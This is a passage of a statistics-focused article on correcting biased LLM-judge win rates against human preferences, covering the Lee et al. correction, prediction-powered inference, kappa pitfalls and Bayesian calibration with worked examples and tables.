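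To test for those preferences, the evaluator has to deliberately change one set of answers, as Dubois and colleagues did with their concise and detailed prompts. Adding bold text and headers without changing the wording gives a cleaner test of formatting. Length is harder to test this way because a longer answer usually contains something new, and people would have to decide whether the additions improve it.

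## From the judge's preferences to human preferences

Even if the evaluator balances the order of the answers and controls for length, a judge will sometimes pick an answer that people like less. If a win rate is meant to reflect human preferences, these choices are measurement errors, and it matters a lot whether they favour one of the systems.

Let $h$ be the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the candidate's answer. The judge's own true win rate is still $\theta$. Suppose the judge agrees with people on a share $a_W$ of the comparisons that people would give to the candidate, and on a share $a_L$ of those they would give to the baseline. Leaving ties aside, the judge picks the candidate when it gets a human win right or a human loss wrong, so

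$$\theta = h\,a_W + (1-h)(1-a_L)$$

### Errors that go equally in both directions

If both accuracies equal $a$, the formula simplifies to

$$\theta = 0.5 + (2a-1)(h-0.5)$$

Equal systems still score 50%, so 50% remains the right null hypothesis, but the judge's errors pull every other win rate towards 50%. If the judge's accuracy $a$ is 80%, a human win rate of 60% becomes a judge win rate of 56%. Detecting 60% with 80% power takes 194 human judgements, while detecting 56% takes 543 judge verdicts. For small differences, the required number grows by a factor of about $1/(2a-1)^2$, which is 2.8 here. Model verdicts are usually cheap enough to offset the larger number needed, but a non-significant result from a noisy judge is weaker evidence of equality than the same result from people.

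### Errors that favour one system

Now suppose the judge is right on 85% of the candidate's human wins and 75% of its losses. If people like the two systems equally, the judge's win rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

In general, equal systems score $0.5 + (a_W - a_L)/2$, so the win rate under the null hypothesis shifts from 50% by half the difference between the two accuracies. With 1,000 comparisons, the expected z-statistic against 50% is 3.2, and the test has about an 89% chance of finding a significant difference when people have no overall preference.

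An evaluator who knew both accuracies exactly could test against 55% instead. A 58% win rate in 1,000 comparisons has a z-statistic of 5.1 against 50% but only 1.9 against 55%, which is not significant at the 5% level. A 50% win rate from this judge would mean that people prefer the candidate only 42% of the time.

With these accuracies, the raw win rate is too high when the human win rate is below 62.5% and too low when it is above. For example, a candidate that people prefer 80% of the time would have a raw win rate of 73%.

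### Solving for the human win rate

Rearranging the first formula, and replacing $\theta$ with the observed win rate $w$, gives an estimate of the human win rate:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{w + a_L - 1}{a_W + a_L - 1}$$

For $w = 0.55$ this is $0.30/0.60 = 50\%$. Epidemiologists introduced the correction in the 1970s to account for screening test errors when estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two accuracies from a calibration set, a smaller group of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided.

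Those estimates are uncertain too, and the interval has to include that. Let $m_W$ and $m_L$ be the numbers of human wins and losses in the calibration set, and let $c = 1.96$. The method first nudges each proportion towards 50%, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{nw + c^2/2}{n + c^2} \qquad \tilde{a}_W = \frac{m_W a_W + 1}{m_W + 2} \qquad \tilde{a}_L = \frac{m_L a_L + 1}{m_L + 2}$$

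The variances of these proportions are

$$V_w = \frac{\tilde{w}(1-\tilde{w})}{n + c^2} \qquad V_W = \frac{\tilde{a}_W(1-\tilde{a}_W)}{m_W + 2} \qquad V_L = \frac{\tilde{a}_L(1-\tilde{a}_L)}{m_L + 2}$$

Putting the adjusted proportions into the correction gives $\tilde{h}$, and the 95% interval is

$$\tilde{h} + d \;\pm\; c\,\frac{\sqrt{V_w + (1-\tilde{h})^2 V_L + \tilde{h}^2 V_W}}{\tilde{a}_W + \tilde{a}_L - 1}$$

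where $d = 2c^2\,[\tilde{h}V_W - (1-\tilde{h})V_L]$ is a small shift of the centre.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 comparisons that humans labeled wins, of which the judge got 85 right, and 100 that humans labeled losses, of which it got 75 right. If the judge then reports 550 wins in 1,000 other comparisons, the interval for the corrected win rate runs from 39.2% to 60.6%. The Wilson interval for the raw win rate is 51.9% to 58.1%, less than a third as wide. About three quarters of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 calibration labels, so even a million judge verdicts would leave the interval about 19 points wide.

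That is worse than not using the judge. If people decided 200 randomly chosen comparisons and preferred the candidate in 100 of them, the Wilson interval would be 43.1% to 56.9%. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their corrected estimate beats human evaluation alone with the same number of human labels. For two equal systems and a judge that is equally accurate whichever system people prefer, the judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons seem to be easier.

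### Results on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older models, each paired with randomly chosen opponents. They treated the human votes as the truth and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They split the votes at random 100 times, each time using 10% for calibration and the rest for testing. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias closer to zero for each. The table gives the human win rates and the performance of the corrected 95% intervals.

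| Model | Human win rate | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 points |
| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 points |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 points |

Coverage is good, although reusing the same votes in every split may slightly inflate it. But the intervals are so wide that even the narrowest would usually fail to distinguish a human win rate of 55% from 50%.

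Correcting the win rates can improve a ranking or make it worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the human order, while the corrected ones did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates gave the human order in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. Dividing by $a_W + a_L - 1$ magnifies the noise, and there were too few labels for the correction to be worth the added noise. When the calibration share rose to 40%, the correction helped again, giving the human order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw win rates.

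### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. If people labelled a random subset of the evaluation's own prompts, those labels also say something directly about the human win rate, and it is wasteful to ignore it. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, explain how to apply it to model evaluation. In its simplest form, for a win rate:

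1. Choose $m$ prompts at random and have people decide them. Score each human verdict $H_i$ as 1 if the person prefers the candidate and 0 otherwise.
2. Have the judge decide the same $m$ prompts, with scores $J_i$, and the remaining $n$ prompts.
3. Calculate the judge's win rate $w$ on the $n$ prompts without human labels.
4. Subtract the judge's score from the human score on each labelled prompt, and average the differences.
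5. Add this average to $w$.

$$\hat{h} = w + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(H_i - J_i)$$

In an example with the same judge, people label 200 randomly chosen prompts, and another 1,000 prompts have no human labels. People prefer the candidate on 100 of the labelled prompts, and the judge disagrees on 15 of those. People prefer the baseline on the other 100, and the judge disagrees on 25. The differences are therefore $+1$ on 15 prompts, $-1$ on 25 and zero on 160, with an average of $-0.05$. Adding this average to the judge's 55% win rate gives an estimated human win rate of 50%.

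The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because any error it makes on average also appears in the labelled subset. A bad judge does add noise, however. The refined version, known as PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{h} = \lambda w + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(H_i - \lambda J_i) \qquad \text{SE}^2 = \frac{\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(J)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(H - \lambda J)}{m}$$

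At $\lambda = 0$ this is just the human average, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the simple version. The value that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(H, J)}{(1 + m/n)\,\text{Var}(J)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.15 and the variance of $J$ is 0.2475, so the best weight is about 0.51. At that weight, the standard error is 2.95 points, compared with 3.51 at full weight and 3.54 for the human labels alone.

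| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge, 1,000 verdicts | 55% | 51.9% to 58.1% |
| Correction of Lee and colleagues | 50% | 39.2% to 60.6% |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.51 | 50% | 44.2% to 55.8% |

To test whether people prefer the candidate, the evaluator can use this estimate and its standard error in the ordinary z-test.

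Boyeau and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's average win rate against other models on Chatbot Arena and found that the method increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%. This usefully reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not replace human evaluation.

### High agreement and false positives

Many researchers skip all this. They have people label a sample, report a high agreement statistic, and then test the raw judge scores. The most common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected if both raters kept their overall rates but chose independently:

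$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two judges in this section have the same kappa but produce different win rates for equal systems. The judge that is right 80% of the time in both directions and the one with accuracies of 85% and 75% both agree with people on 80% of comparisons between equal systems. The agreement expected by chance is 50% for both, so both have a kappa of 0.60. The win rate is 50% with the first judge and 55% with the second.

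A higher kappa limits how far the judge's errors can shift the win rate, but doesn't prevent the shift. If the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of comparisons between equal systems, kappa is 0.81, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The win rate is then 50% if the judge's errors favour both systems equally, but 59.5% if they all favour the candidate. In the second case, a z-test on 200 comparisons has a 79% chance of finding a significant difference.

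Arawjo, whose evalstats package runs tests on small evaluations, measured the problem by simulation. The simulations generated human scores for groups with no true difference, then judge scores with known faults: random noise, a fixed bonus for one group, a bias toward long answers, or a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The main set covered 2,046 such scenarios for each of nine standard tests, with each scenario repeated 200 times.

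On 1-to-5 ratings, false positives from the raw scores were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and fell to 5% only above 0.99. On binary data, a higher kappa did mean fewer false positives, but a kappa of 0.81 still came with a rate of about 37%. (These tests compare the average scores of groups, not a win rate with 50%.)

The false positive rate can peak at high agreement because a judge with less random noise makes a false difference easier to detect. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge adds 0.3 to every answer in one group. With 100 answers per group and no other error, the false difference is significant 56% of the time. If the judge's scores also have random noise with a standard deviation of 2, its agreement with people is far lower, but the rate drops to about 16%. Agreement itself doesn't cause the problem, since simulated judges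 with no bias had a false positive rate of about 5% at every level of agreement.

Arawjo also gives a real example, with 860 essays by students learning English on four topics with nearly equal human scores (p = 0.47). Six models scored each essay, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. The prediction-powered correction raised the p-value to 0.31. Across 300 random choices of which essays had human labels, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time.

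In the main simulations, the corrected tests had average false positive rates of 4% to 5%, compared with 15% to 17% for the uncorrected ones. On real judge data, the uncorrected rates were 57% to 97%. That check was deliberately harsh because it gave the same items to different judges and treated each judge's scores as a separate group, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary evaluations go wrong.

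### What a judge is worth in human labels

The gain from adding a judge depends on the correlation $r$ between its scores and the human scores. With $m$ labels and $n$ other verdicts, the evaluation is as precise as one with

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - r^2\,\dfrac{n}{m+n}}$$

human labels and no judge. In the example $r^2$ is 0.36, so 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts are worth 287 labels. With unlimited verdicts they would be worth 314. Arawjo recommends a judge with $r^2$ of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using one below 0.2.

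Some judges fall well short of that. On 1,293 Chatbot Arena comparisons in Arawjo's data, the correlation between human votes and the verdicts of four models was only 0.24, so $r^2$ was 0.06. At that level, even unlimited verdicts could add only about 6% to the value of the labels. The 50% gain of Boyeau and colleagues implies an $r^2$ of at least a third. They used GPT-4 as the judge and compared different pairs of models, and both differences may explain some of the gap, since votes between closely matched models are harder to predict.

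The formula can also be used to plan how many human labels to collect. Detecting a human win rate of 60% with 80% power takes 194 human labels without a judge, or about 132 human labels plus 1,000 verdicts from the example's judge.

Arawjo mainly advises choosing the prompts for human labelling at random and aiming for at least 30 labels per condition. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions should do so on separate data, because a judge tuned on the labelled prompts will make fewer errors on them than on others, which makes the correction too small.

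Thirty labels are enough for a reasonably valid test but not for a powerful one. Combined with 1,000 verdicts from the example's judge, they are as informative as 46 labels alone, which gives 80% power only if people prefer the candidate at least about 70% of the time.

### When raw verdicts are the right data

Raw judge scores are the right data when the judge's own preference is under study, so Arawjo's warning never to run tests directly on them is too broad as a general rule. In the earlier study of affiliation bias, one model favoured the highly ranked affiliations 64.5% of the time. People who cared only about the papers' content would favour neither group, so correcting the model's verdicts to match theirs would give 50% and erase the finding. Raw verdicts are also the right data for measuring position bias, or for a team that will use the judge to filter training data and needs to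 know which answers the judge will keep. Arawjo allows for such cases in a related rule, which requires researchers to report agreement with people unless the judges are "themselves the object of study".

The rule is sound for the usual claim, that one system's answers are better. It applies even when a check of the labelled prompts finds no bias, because that check has little power. In the example, the judge wrongly favoured the candidate on 25 labelled prompts and the baseline on 15. The exact p-value for that imbalance is 0.15, so an evaluator with 200 labels could easily conclude that the errors were balanced, yet the same bias would probably produce a significant result in the full evaluation.

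### Earlier Bayesian methods

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the same model of judge errors before most of this work. Its first method, Bayesian win rate sampling, draws the two accuracies and the judge's win rate from their posterior distributions and puts them into the correction formula. It does this 10,000 times for each judge and pools the results. The second method, a Bayesian version of the 1979 Dawid-Skene model, treats the human verdicts as unknown and infers them, along with each judge's accuracies, from the pattern of agreement among several judges. It can therefore run without human labels.

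The table shows the average error in the estimated human win rate, in percentage points. In the last two columns, the labels came from a different pair of systems.

| Dataset | Raw win rate | Dawid-Skene, no labels | Dawid-Skene, other labels | Sampling, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
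| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 13.8 | – | – |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.6 | – | – |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 18.8 | – | – |

The results are mixed, and on HANNA and MT-Bench every calibrated estimate was worse than the raw win rate. The version without labels assumes that judges make their errors independently. If they all favour long answers, their agreement makes each judge look more accurate than it is.

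Both methods improved when given human labels on the systems being compared, and labelling about 30% of the data was usually enough to beat the raw win rate. But the raw win rate is easy to beat with that many labels. In an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, 30% is 300 labels, which would give a standard error of about 3 points without any judge.

### Calibration data from other systems

Prediction-powered inference doesn't generally let evaluators measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse the result for every new candidate, which would save a lot of money. Suppose people preferred the first system on 75% of an old labelled set, and the judge has the same accuracies as before. The average human-minus-judge difference on that set is $0.75 \times 0.15 - 0.25 \times 0.25 = +0.05$. Adding it to the judge's 55% for two equal systems gives 60% instead of the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues' correction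 still gives 50%, because it needs only the two accuracies to stay the same, not the share of human wins. They present this as the correction's main advantage over prediction-powered inference.

But the accuracies probably won't stay the same. Gao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro, under one prompt, agreed with people on 80% of comparisons where people preferred one side but only 43% where people preferred the other, even after averaging over both answer orders. They suggest that when one system is much better, its wins are easy for a judge to recognise, but its occasional losses are harder to spot.

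A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the difference in quality between two answers follows a normal distribution across prompts, and the judge measures it with unbiased noise. If the judge is right 80% of the time when the systems are equal, then when a candidate has a 75% human win rate, the judge will be right on about 86% of the candidate's wins and 75% of its losses. The judge would correctly give equal systems a 50% win rate, but adjusting that rate with the accuracies from the 75% pair would wrongly lower it to 41%.

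Gao and colleagues advise against using labels from other systems unless the judge's win rate was similar there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that accuracies may change with the answer's length or style or the type of prompt, and suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers. Labelling a random sample of the new comparisons is safer than either approach.

### Too few labels, or the wrong ones

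Prediction-powered inference depends on the human-checked comparisons being a random sample. If people checked only the comparisons that the judge gave to the candidate, they would overturn 23% of those verdicts, given the example's judge and two equal systems. The average difference would be $-0.23$, and the estimated human win rate would be 32%. Less extreme selection causes less bias, but the bias doesn't shrink with more labels. In Arawjo's simulations of non-random labelling, the corrected paired t-test had an average false positive rate of about 5%, but its rate in the worst scenario was 22%.

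When labels are few, the weight $\lambda$ is also hard to estimate, and the method can do worse than the human labels alone. The evalstats package reduces this problem by resampling the labelled prompts and moving $\lambda$ towards the share of resamples in which the judge looks informative. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in $\lambda$, and reports no corrected results when there are fewer than 15 labels.

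Perfect agreement in a small sample can also hide uncertainty. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled prompts, every difference between their verdicts is zero, so the correction changes nothing and adds no uncertainty. But the judge could still disagree with people on up to about 10% of prompts in general. If it disagreed on 10% and every error favoured the candidate, the candidate's win rate would be 10 points too high. Arawjo suggests adding two invented prompts to the labelled set, one with an error in each direction, and disclosing them.

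### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. The choice of rule affects the result. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer the candidate's answer. The human win rate is 60% if one randomly chosen person judges each prompt, but close to 100% if a large panel decides by majority vote.

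Prediction-powered inference works with either definition. For the first, the evaluator can use a single random person's vote on each labelled prompt. These votes are noisy, but they still give an unbiased estimate of the share of people's votes that the candidate would win. Averaging several people's votes on each prompt makes the estimate more precise. However, the judge adds little when people disagree. If people split 60 to 40 in the candidate's favour on every prompt, no judge can agree with a random person more than 60% of the time, and its verdicts add nothing to the human labels because the prompt doesn't help predict a person's vote. Arawjo therefore cautions against using model judges for qualities on which human raters can't agree.
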